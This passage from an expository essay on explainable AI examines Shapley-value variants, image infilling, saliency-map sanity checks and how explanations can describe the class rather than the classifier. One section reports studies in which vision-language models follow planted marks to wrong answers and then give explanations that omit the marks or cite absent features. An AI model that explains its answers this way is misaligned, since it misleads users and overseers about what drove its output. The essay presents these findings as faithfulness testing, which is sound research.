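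Haufe and colleagues argue that the statistical association property is necessary even for finding faults in a model, since an expert who sees a highlighted wall may reject a good classifier. This is a strong reason not to reject a classifier because of a highlighted wall, but a weak reason to leave the wall out of the explanation. The auditor needs to know both that the classifier uses the wall and whether the wall's brightness is related to the class. The auditor can check the relation to the class without any explanation method, by comparing the walls behind the cows with the walls behind the camels.

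This defense of the scores assumes that they accurately reflect what the classifier uses. In Example A we can check them against the weights, but for a deep network we have to test the method that produces them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience*, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with a faint watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, some with the watermark on half of each, and some with no watermark. For the first group, the watermark was a shortcut, and the networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was unrelated to the class. For the second group, it could be at most a suppressor, since the networks might learn to subtract it from the image of the animal.

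They then applied five attribution methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. The watermark stood out in the attribution maps for all the networks. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned, it should have stood out most for those that used it as a shortcut. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much attribution the area received, while the watermark's relation to the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter.

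Even networks trained without watermarks probably responded to them a little, since their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark. Attributing some of their output to the watermark was therefore not necessarily wrong. But the maps barely reflected how much more the shortcut networks relied on it. With these methods, a bright watermark in a map could mean a shortcut, a suppressor or a conspicuous shape, so the claim that a score is at least correct about the model needs evidence for each method and type of network.

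### What "using a feature" means

Even when we know exactly what a classifier computes, we may be unsure whether it uses a particular feature. In Haufe and colleagues' Example B, X1 = Y − X2, and X2 is again independent of Y. The best classifier adds the two features, which gives exactly Y, so it is always right. X2 cancels out of its output.

Suppose Y = 1 and X2 = 3, so X1 = −2. The output is −2 + 3 = 1. If X2 had been 0 in the world, X1 would have been 1, and the output would still have been 1. But if someone changes only the recorded value of X2 to 0, the output becomes −2 + 0 = −2, and the classifier returns the wrong class.

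The same thing would happen in the zoo if the classifier corrected for the light perfectly. Turning up a lamp that shines on both the animal and the wall would leave the output unchanged, but painting the wall white would change it. The classifier needs the wall to keep the light from affecting its answer.

Haufe and colleagues think such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature" or "basing its decision" on one. These phrases are still usable if the speaker specifies whether they mean an edit to one number in the input or a change in the world that may alter several numbers at once. Methods that hide or edit pixels, such as the removal tests, examine the first kind of change.

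The difference matters outside image classification too. If a hiring model gives an applicant's sex a non-zero weight, it may be treating men and women differently, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another measurement so that its output doesn't depend on sex. An auditor can't tell which from the weight alone, and has to find out how sex is related to the other measurements and to job performance.

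## Attribution scores that follow the model or the data

To find out how a classifier uses one feature, an auditor has to decide how to treat the other features that normally occur with it. The Shapley value, one of the most widely used attribution scores, has two main versions that treat those other features differently, and one version can give a high score to a feature the classifier never uses.

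Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. Imagine that the players join one at a time. Each player gets credit for the amount the earnings rise when they join, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. If v(S) is what a group S would earn without the others, and n is the number of players, player i's share is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

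The sum covers every group S that does not include i. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. This division is provably the only one that meets a certain set of conditions, including that the shares add up to what the whole team earns.

For a classifier, the players are the features of one input, and the earnings are the output, so v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. But a classifier can't run on part of an input, so whoever computes the scores has to fill in the other features, and Shapley's conditions don't specify how.

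### Filling in the unknown features

The observational value averages the output over inputs that share the known feature values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional value keeps the known values and draws the remaining features, R, from the whole dataset, as if they had nothing to do with the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

If the known feature is a hump, the observational value uses mostly desert backgrounds, because most humped animals in the dataset stand in deserts. The interventional value uses deserts and meadows as often as they occur in the whole dataset. Some papers call the two values "conditional" and "marginal", or "on-manifold" and "off-manifold". Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two values match only when the features are independent.

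Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP software in 2017, defined their scores with the observational value but used the interventional value as an easier approximation. Researchers still disagree about which is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software packages use the interventional value, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational value standard.

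### A feature the model never reads

Suppose x1 measures how sandy the ground looks and x2 measures how humped the animal looks. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The classifier's score for "camel" is f(x) = x1, so it ignores the animal. The picture shows a humped animal on sand, with x = (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional value | Observational value |
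|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sand (x1) | 1 | 1 |
| Hump (x2) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only in the third row. With a correlation of 0.8, pictures with x2 = 1 have an average x1 of 0.8, so someone who knows only about the hump can expect an output of 0.8. There are two orders in which the features can join, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences:

interventional score for sand: ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1

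interventional score for the hump: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

observational score for sand: ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6

observational score for the hump: ½ × [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue against the observational value. They distinguish an object's features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, regardless of what causes what outside the computer. They therefore measure the effect of one number by setting it and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged, which gives the interventional value.

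The observational scores are even more misleading for the cow in the desert. With x = (1, −1), the classifier's output is still 1, and adding a hump to the picture would not change it. But the scores are 1.4 for the sand and −0.4 for the missing hump, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier used the missing hump as evidence against "camel".

### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right value depends on what people want to know. They consider the interventional value suited to learning about a particular model and the observational value suited to learning about the world that the data came from.

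They first trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI's interventional score was zero. When they included BMI among the features to explain, its observational score was not zero, because BMI is correlated with the features in the model. Including it also made the other features' observational scores relatively smaller, so these scores depend partly on which features the analyst chooses to list.

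The right score for BMI depends on the question being asked. Chen and colleagues suggest that the observational score could reveal that a model indirectly depends on a sensitive attribute its developers removed. They add that an analyst could also detect this dependence by checking the correlations directly.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether borrowers on a lending website would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, starting at the top. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking, because some of the features changed under the observational ranking had little or no effect on the output.

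This result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model with weights β, the interventional score of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's average. That is exactly how much the output falls when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment still confirms that interventional scores describe edits to the model's input, but real applicants might not be able to make the same changes, and changing one feature, such as the amount they request, might change others.

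The observational value did better in the third experiment. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and picked 40 genes at random. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley value. The observational ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff.

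A Lasso model tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. If it drops the gene that matters, that gene gets an interventional score of zero, while its observational score still gives it some of the credit. Interventional scores found more of the 40 genes with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, than with the Lasso model. This worked about as well as using observational scores with the Lasso model, and it took seconds rather than six hours.

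### Association and cause

The observational value helped find causal genes, but it does not measure causal effects. Suppose x1 and x2 in the earlier example are genes instead of sand and a hump, and only the first affects the response to a drug. The second gene still gets a score of 0.4 because it is correlated with the first, but a biologist who silenced only the second would see no change in the response. The score is useful for deciding which genes to test, but it does not replace the tests.

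*Null importance* (2026) counts a feature as causally relevant only if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the outcome, and distinguishes this from statistical association and usefulness for prediction. A Shapley value can have the opposite sign to the causal effect. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset whose features could be the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, doctors give intensive treatment to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, and the death rates are as follows.

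| | Intensive treatment | Ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 40% | 50% |
| Mild illness | 8% | 10% |

Intensive treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. If a model has learned all four rates exactly, the treatment's observational score for a severely ill patient who gets it is +5 percentage points, because most patients who get it are severely ill. The interventional score is −3 points, which at least has the right sign.

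But the interventional score has the right sign only because the model's inputs include how ill the patient is. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the best model would predict a 37% death rate with intensive treatment and 14% without it, and both scores would be +11 points. "Interventional" refers to an intervention on the model's input, so the score reflects a causal effect only to the extent that the model has learned a causal relationship.

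### Inputs unlike the training data

Chen and colleagues used only linear models, whose weights are the same for every input. But a deep network may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, and computing the interventional value often creates such inputs. Frye and colleagues illustrate this by keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling in the rest from other digits chosen at random, which produces jumbles that nobody would write.

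Freiesleben and König think this is a serious problem for the claim that such scores are true to the model. Models trained on the same data, with similar test results, can disagree about inputs outside that data. Freiesleben and König accept that such inputs can help with debugging or checking robustness, but they think people usually want to know how a model behaves on inputs like its training data. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) goes further and defines a valid attribution as one that uses no synthetic inputs.

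Frye and colleagues also tested the interventional and observational scores on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, which was 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A model detected all the outliers, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the first five features. The interventional scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. The observational scores failed far less often.

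But this standard concerns why a case is an outlier, not what the model computed. Combining features from two cases often produces a real outlier, so the model may have correctly flagged many of the synthetic inputs. The experiment shows that interventional scores can explain the class poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they misrepresent the model.

Frye and colleagues' example about sex discrimination is more worrying for an auditor. They trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The second version made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of people, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The observational scores for the two versions were similar. The zero is correct in the sense that editing the recorded sex has no effect on the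 output, but it isn't evidence of fairness, because the network may still infer sex from other features.

The extrapolation objection is convincing for jumbled digits, which no user will ever submit, but much less convincing for a cow on sand, because people do photograph cows in deserts. Even if the training data has no such picture, an auditor has good reason to test one. People's preferences are not a good guide either. In a study reported by *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version of the Shapley value that analysts rated clearest draws every unknown feature independently, which makes unrealistic inputs even more common.

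### Hiding part of a picture

With images, the choice is what to replace the hidden pixels with. The simplest replacement is a fixed color, such as gray, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a special case of the interventional value. This is still common. For example, *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) replaces every hidden pixel with a fixed baseline when it computes Shapley values. Blurring looks less artificial, but *IBO* (2024) notes that it obscures information without removing it. Similarly, *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that replacing each patch with its own average color hides less from a classifier than using one color for all the patches, especially when the patches are small.

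Alternatively, a generative model can fill in the removed parts with plausible content. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) look for the parts of an image that would most change the decision if the classifier had not seen them, and fill in those parts based on the rest of the image. This is close to the observational value, since the replacement depends on the visible part of the image. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added the same kind of infilling to three attribution methods, including LIME, and reported improvements over blur, noise and gray.

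In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared three ways of filling the patches that LIME hides in ImageNet photographs. They filled each patch with its average color, with content from the DeepFill network, or with content from a newer network, LaMa.

| Replacement | Distance from real photographs | Average saliency score | Agreement between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
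|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average color | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.65 | 0.72 | 9.0 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.73 | 0.85 | 12.4 |

Lower is better in every column except agreement. The distance measures how much the filled pictures differ from real ones in a neural network's internal features. The saliency score is low when the classifier can confidently recognize the class from a small crop around the highest-scoring patches. For the last three columns, the two networks also repainted a five-pixel border around each hidden patch.

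LaMa's pictures were clearly the most realistic, but the explanations improved much less. LaMa's best saliency score, with a three-pixel border, was −1.82. The middle half of each method's scores spanned more than 1, so a difference of about 0.2 is small. The saliency score also improves when an explanation finds a recognizable object, which may not be what the classifier used.

In a photograph of a Band-Aid, LIME did not give the Band-Aid the highest score with any of eight ways of choosing a replacement color. Lindl and colleagues explain that LIME works poorly when the new color resembles the old one or when the outline of the patch reveals what was there. With LaMa, LIME did pick out the Band-Aid. But a realistic picture can still contain the feature that was supposed to be removed. In another photograph, LaMa redrew three rose hips from traces at the edge of the hidden area. Extending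 the area by eight pixels removed them, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

Like the generators that make counterfactual images, an infilling network reproduces the correlations in its training pictures. If it has mostly seen camels in deserts, it will probably replace hidden sand around a camel with more sand. A classifier that responds only to sand will then still return "camel", and the sand will get too little credit, as it did in the example with two features.

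Large infills cause other problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a generative model to repaint an image's most important patches so that the classifier returns its second-ranked class. It repaints at most half the image because the generative model often just adds another object when it repaints more. Infilling makes more sense when someone wants to know how the classifier would respond to that particular replacement. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical studies that replace a lesion with realistic healthy tissue, which shows what a classifier would return if the lesion were absent.

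The choice of replacement doesn't always affect the results. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) got nearly identical results with blurred pixels and with zeros. But in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), switching from blur to average color changed the ranking of the attribution methods. An auditor who has tried only one replacement can't tell whether a different one would change their results.

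### Testing the slogan

"True to the model or true to the data" is a useful reminder that the two scores measure different things, but both halves are overstated. Interventional scores are true to the model in that they correctly reflect how its output responds to certain edits. However, they also depend on what replaces the unknown features, and some of those edits may produce inputs that tell us little about how the model behaves in use.

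The claim that observational scores follow the data is less accurate, because the observational value averages the model's outputs, not the true classes. If a classifier returns the same output for every picture, every feature gets a score of zero, however well humps distinguish camels from cows. Suppressors, such as the gray wall at the zoo, also get nonzero scores even though they have no association with the class.

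Frye and colleagues show that the slogan does hold as the model's output approaches the true probability of the label, P(y | x), because the observational value then approaches P(y | x_S), the probability of the label given only the known features. They checked this with a model that predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 combinations of those drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results matched the first model's observational scores.

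Two models with the same outputs on the data always get the same observational scores. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it is a serious drawback for an auditor looking for shortcuts. Suppose sand and humps are perfectly correlated in the dataset, and one classifier uses only sand while another uses only humps. For a camel in a desert, both classifiers get observational scores of 0.5 for each feature. The interventional scores are 1 for sand and 0 for humps for the first classifier, and the reverse for the second, so the auditor can tell that the first will fail on a cow in a desert.

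Some methods calculate scores without running the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained a network to estimate Shapley values from a table of inputs and a model's recorded outputs. They acknowledge that it cannot recover a particular model's scores, since models with identical outputs can have different Shapley values, and they say they aim to be true to the data instead. Li and Ting's DFAX also needs only inputs and recorded outputs. It gives a feature a high score if its value is common among inputs that the classifier put in the same class and rare among the others. Li and Ting point out that if the true labels replace the recorded outputs, the same calculation explains the structure of the classes without a classifier.

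## Explanations that describe the class instead of the classifier

A calculation that uses only images and their true labels describes the classes. It is harder to tell whether an explanation describes the class or the classifier when the method runs the classifier but takes much of the explanation's content from other sources, such as sentences people wrote about the class, the labels, or the outlines of the objects in the picture.

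### Sentences about birds

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that writes a reason for each output of a bird classifier. For example, it writes that a bird is a western grebe because it has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". They meant these sentences to justify the output, not to report how the model determines it, because justifications may be more useful to people who don't know how a network works.

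The classifier sorts photographs into 200 species and is right 84% of the time. A second network receives the classifier's internal features for the photograph, along with the predicted species, and writes a sentence one word at a time. It learned from sentences in which people had described the birds in the photographs, without trying to explain why a bird belonged to its species. Part of its training rewarded it for matching those descriptions. The other part used the reward

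R(w) = p(C | w)

where w is the sentence, C is the true species, and p is the probability that a separate text classifier gives to that species after reading only the sentence. The reward is therefore high when a reader could identify the species from the sentence.

Neither part of the training depends on which features changed the bird classifier's output. If the classifier recognized grebes by the water around them, the second network could still learn to write about red eyes, because it receives the species as an input.

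Hendricks and colleagues tested how much of the text came from the species label by giving the system wrong labels. When they entered "painted bunting" for a photograph of a cliff swallow, the sentence mentioned colors that the bird didn't have. For a yellow-orange Baltimore oriole, the same wrong label produced a sentence that mentioned red and yellow, so the photograph also had some influence.

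Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system wrote for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. A version that never received the photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species came second, at 2.92. The bird watchers were good judges of whether a sentence fits a species, but they had no way to tell from what they saw what the classifier had used.

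*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a check that can catch colors mentioned in a sentence but absent from the photograph. It splits the sentence into phrases such as "red belly", looks for a matching region in the photograph, and scores the match. If the photograph does show a red belly, the phrase will pass whether or not the classifier used that feature. Gulshad and colleagues classify such text as rationalization, which people can understand but which lacks the causal link between the input and the output.

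More recent methods often use a general-purpose model to describe a classifier's behavior in words. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does It Look There?* that this makes the explanation less faithful, since it may include things the general-purpose model made up. Their method groups similar patterns in saliency maps and tracks how these patterns change along with the classifier's confidence during training. It doesn't use a general-purpose model, but it depends on the saliency maps being right.

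### Models that explain their own answers

The same vision-language model can answer a question about a picture and then explain its answer. But the model has also learned a lot about what cows, camels and birds usually look like, so its explanation may mention a feature that is true of the class but did not affect the answer.

Several recent tests change something that affects the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colors of polygons in pictures, then added marks endorsing a wrong answer. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple. With the marks added, it called the polygon red and wrote as though it had seen that color.

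This model gave the wrong answer indicated by the marks in 44 of 50 scenes that it had got right without them. In 40 of those 44, its explanation did not mention the marks. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the errors rose to 49, but only 6 of the explanations mentioned neither cue. Most of the explanations that mentioned a cue named only the written hint. Rahimiakbar and colleagues report that *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) also found that models mention subtle cues in images less often than explicit cues in text.

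The results vary between models. Qwen3.5-9B gave the endorsed answer in only 8 of the 48 scenes with marks, and its explanation omitted the marks in 2 of those 8. When an explanation omits the marks, it is unclear whether the model detected them but didn't report them, or never recognized them as marks.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary photographs. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the test measures how much the model's answer probabilities shift. If explanations reported what affected the model's answers, they would mention an object more often when removing it caused a larger shift. The table shows the average correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object, for eight open models. A correlation of 0 would mean the two were unrelated.

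| | Questions about everyday scenes | Judging whether a statement fits a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, then explains | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Model reasons, then answers | 0.20 | 0.13 |

These correlations are weak, although errors in the test probably lower them. People checked 141 examples and found a faulty edit or a wrong description of the edit in about 12% of them. The editing itself wasn't the main cause of the shifts. For one model that answered first, redrawing the picture without removing anything shifted the probabilities by 0.035 on average, while removing an object shifted them by 0.096.

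Explanations written after the answer did better, which may seem surprising because a reason given afterwards sounds more like a rationalization. One possible cause is that the model already has the answer when it writes the explanation. This would make the explanation more relevant to the answer without giving the model any access to the calculation that produced the answer.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) starts with the explanation instead. It asks a model for its answer and reasons, edits the evidence the model cites, and asks again. In one example, a model cited a racket's strings. Ding and colleagues replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. It was citing a feature that rackets generally have but that was no longer in the picture.

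A model passes a test if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited picture. The answer doesn't always have to change. A car without headlights is still recognizable by its tires and windshield, but the explanation must no longer mention the headlights. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored 0.44 to 0.57.

Ding and colleagues say that failing the test is evidence that the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior, while passing means only that the test found no inconsistency. A model could pass by writing a justification that fits the edited picture for an answer it reached in some other way. Most of the models in these tests are fairly small, so the exact rates may not apply to the largest systems.

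### Explainers trained on labeled images

Class knowledge can enter a heatmap as well as a sentence. Stalder and colleagues train a second network, the Explainer, to produce a mask for each class. A mask keeps some pixels of the picture and hides the others. The classifier itself stays fixed, and training adjusts the Explainer to lower

L = L_class + λ₁·L_entropy + λ₂·L_area + λ₃·L_smooth

The λs set the weights of the last three terms. L_class is low when the classifier returns the correct labels for the part of the picture the mask keeps. L_entropy is low when the classifier is uncertain about the hidden part. L_area favors small masks but penalizes any that cover less than a set minimum. L_smooth penalizes masks with ragged edges.

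The "correct labels" are the ones in the dataset, not the classifier's outputs. Suppose the training set includes the cow in the desert and the classifier returns "camel" for it. L_class then trains the Explainer to find the part of the picture that would make the classifier return "cow", which is probably the cow's body. This helps show whether the classifier can detect a cow at all, but it doesn't explain why it returned "camel". Stalder and colleagues chose the dataset's labels partly to handle classes that the classifier misses, and they assume the classifier does very well on its training images. They say the classifier's outputs might be a better choice if it often reported classes that weren't in the image.

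The classifier still limits what the Explainer can learn. If a classifier recognizes camels only by sand, a mask that keeps the camel and hides the sand will have a high loss. But the loss terms for area and smoothness don't depend on the classifier. They make it hard for a mask to show scattered pixels like those that were enough for the CIFAR-10 networks. If a source tag is smaller than the minimum area, the mask also has to include other parts of the image.

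The masks have sharp borders that closely follow the objects, and Stalder and colleagues report that they score better than masks from other methods on standard measures for outlining objects. We would expect this if the classifiers used whole objects, but also if the Explainer had learned to outline objects. Researchers often use its design for that task, although Stalder and colleagues trained it from scratch to avoid bringing in knowledge from an outlining dataset. A better test would be to train an Explainer for a classifier known to rely on the background and check whether its masks select the background.

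Kadar and Gilboa (2024), in *DXAI*, had to choose between an explanation that fits the classifier and one that people can understand. They split an image x into a neutral part ψ and a part that distinguishes its class, x − ψ, which is the explanation. With c classes, ψ is the image closest to x for which the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/c. They found that searching for ψ directly produces an explanation that looks like noise.

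They therefore trained a generative model to convert images from one class to another, and used it to separate the two parts. For pictures of peppers that differ in color, the class part shows the color, which a heatmap can't do. Gradually subtracting the class part makes the classifier less certain, so the classifier does respond to something in it. But the class part may also include differences that the classifier ignores, as realistic counterfactual images do, so the noise was more direct evidence about the classifier, even if it showed little about peppers.

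### Maps that mostly trace edges

A saliency map can seem to show that a classifier used an object even when the method that produced the map doesn't depend on the classifier or on any training data. For example, an edge detector uses neither, but it outlines the bird in a photograph, and a viewer could easily mistake that outline for evidence that a classifier used the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that the maps from some popular methods look very similar to this, and they proposed two checks.

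The first check randomizes the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo and colleagues made a saliency map for a trained network. They then replaced the weights in the layer closest to the output with random numbers, made the map again, and continued layer by layer until the network had lost everything it had learned. If the map is still the same at the end, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

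In the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Since the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, the network could only guess on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map looks the same for both networks, it can't show how the images relate to the labels.

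| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the patterns in a late layer, weighted by their effect on the output | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Works like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and Guided BackProp | Failed |
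| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Multiply pixel values by gradients, or nearly so | Mixed |

For the mixed cases, a person could still make out the bird after many layers had been randomized. These methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture shows through even when the gradient is random. But the pixels that counted for the class and those that counted against it changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer who saw only the brightness of the map would miss this change.

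Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges appear in the gradient map of a very small network, which passes one filter over the picture and adds up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby results are positive. In a uniform area the same ones are positive everywhere, so the map is flat there and changes only at edges. The edges come from the network's design and the picture, so they appear even without training.

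Failing the checks is more informative than passing them. A map that fails doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the classifier. Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, but the map may still describe inaccurately what the classifier does.

### Criticism of the checks

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the weight randomization check depends on the images used. If every picture has one object on a plain background, for example, there may be only one place for any map to highlight, so the maps of a trained and a random network can look alike.

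The paper instead uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape, another the digit, and a third has random weights. Both the plain gradient and Guided BackProp pass on these pictures. Their maps for the trained networks highlight the object that determines the label and differ visibly from their maps for the random network.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the weight check on chest X-rays and also found that Guided BackProp passed. A method passed if randomizing all the classifier's weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Five of eight methods failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and two failed on X-rays of pneumonia.

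Guided BackProp's maps therefore contain some information about the network in some settings. This weakens the conclusion that the maps don't depend on the classifier, but it doesn't make them safe to use on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found no change in them. Users need to check a method on images like their own.

### Scoring a map against an outline

Many studies score a saliency map by how well it overlaps an outline that a person drew around the object or lesion. The score measures faithfulness only if the classifier used the outlined region.

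Suppose a classifier returns "camel" if at least 20 of a picture's 100 squares show sand, and "cow" otherwise. One photograph has a camel in 30 squares, sand in 40 and sky in 30. Overlap is again the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

| Map | Overlap with the camel's outline | Output after graying out the marked squares |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: marks the 40 squares of sand | 0 / 70 = 0 | "Cow" |
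| Unfaithful: marks 25 squares of camel and 3 of sky | 25 / 33 = 0.76 | "Camel" |

The first map gets the worst possible score because it correctly shows the shortcut that the bad classifier uses. The second would get a good score in most studies, even though it doesn't show the shortcut.

Arun and colleagues measured how well saliency maps locate disease on chest X-rays. They acknowledge that the maps were not designed for this, but point out that clinical researchers use them this way. They treated the brightness of each pixel in a map as a prediction that it lay inside the region marked by experts. Their score, which would be 1 for a perfect map, combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the region) with recall (the share of the region that is highlighted).

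| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Average of the regions marked in other patients | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second row is for a single fixed map that uses neither the classifier nor the patient's X-ray. It beat every saliency method except XRAI on pneumonia, because pneumonia tends to appear in similar places. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, located disease best on both sets of X-rays but failed the weight check on both. For pneumonia, the maps from integrated gradients and Guided BackProp located the disease about as well when the network's weights were random as when they were trained.

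These results are strong evidence against using saliency maps to find lesions, and Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to find them instead. The results are weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent how the classifier makes its decisions, because nobody had established that it used the lesions.

Another criterion used by Arun and colleagues has the same problem. They trained two networks of the same design and rated a method higher if it produced similar maps for both, though they conceded that the maps need not be similar. Similar maps are desirable if they are supposed to show the disease, but two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ.

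The pictures with two objects avoid much of this difficulty because, unlike with the artificial T and L images, the task determines which object the network has to use. When the label depends only on the shape, a network that labels new pictures accurately has to use the shape. The network that names the digit provides a second test, because its map for the same picture should highlight the digit. An edge detector would mark both objects in both cases. The benchmark still can't show which part of the shape the network uses, and success on simple composite pictures doesn't guarantee success on X-rays.

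### What people assume about a classifier

People may accept a map that highlights the object because they would have used the object themselves to classify the image. For example, Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated Guided BackProp highly.

Folke, Li and colleagues found in earlier research that people tend to expect a classifier to make decisions the way they do. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), they tested whether explanations correct this assumption. In the experiment, 160 people predicted which of two classes an ImageNet classifier had returned for a picture. When the classifier was wrong, the choices were its output and the true class. Some of the errors were on natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but that classifiers confidently get wrong.

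One group saw only the pictures. The other groups also saw saliency maps, or example images chosen to teach them how the classifier separates the two classes, or both. The table shows how often a typical participant would predict the classifier's output correctly, which guessing would do half the time. These rates are calculated from the coefficients that Folke and colleagues report.

| | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
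|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary photograph, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial photograph, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people usually predicted that the classifier would give the right answer, even when it didn't. Saliency maps helped most with the errors, but only brought people's accuracy on them close to chance. They also made people slightly worse at predicting the correct outputs.

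Part of this improvement may come from general doubt rather than understanding. On ordinary photographs, the maps roughly halved the odds that a person would predict the classifier was correct, whether it was right or wrong. If the maps had shown people which outputs were errors, the odds should have fallen much more for the wrong ones. They fell by almost two-thirds for natural adversarial photographs, so the maps gave some extra warning there. Folke and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier tends to focus on strange features in those pictures, which people can see on the map. When a classifier makes a mistake while focusing on the object, the map gives people little reason to stop assuming that it sees what they see.

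## When a finding about the model supports a claim about the class

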